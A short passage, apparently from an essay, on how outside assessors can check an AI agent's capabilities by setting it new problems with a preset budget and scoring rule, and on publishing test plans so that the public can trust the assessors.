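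An assessor can evaluate the agent itself by giving it new problems, with a budget and a scoring rule set in advance. The company has to let the assessor run the agent and measure the results, but it doesn't have to reveal how it trains its models. This is probably the best evidence an outsider can get about what an agent can do. It is weaker evidence about past claims, because an agent that does well on new problems may still have had help with the one in the announcement.

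The public still has to trust the assessor, as with METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic. An assessor can make that easier by publishing the test plan before seeing the results and listing any evidence the company refused to provide.
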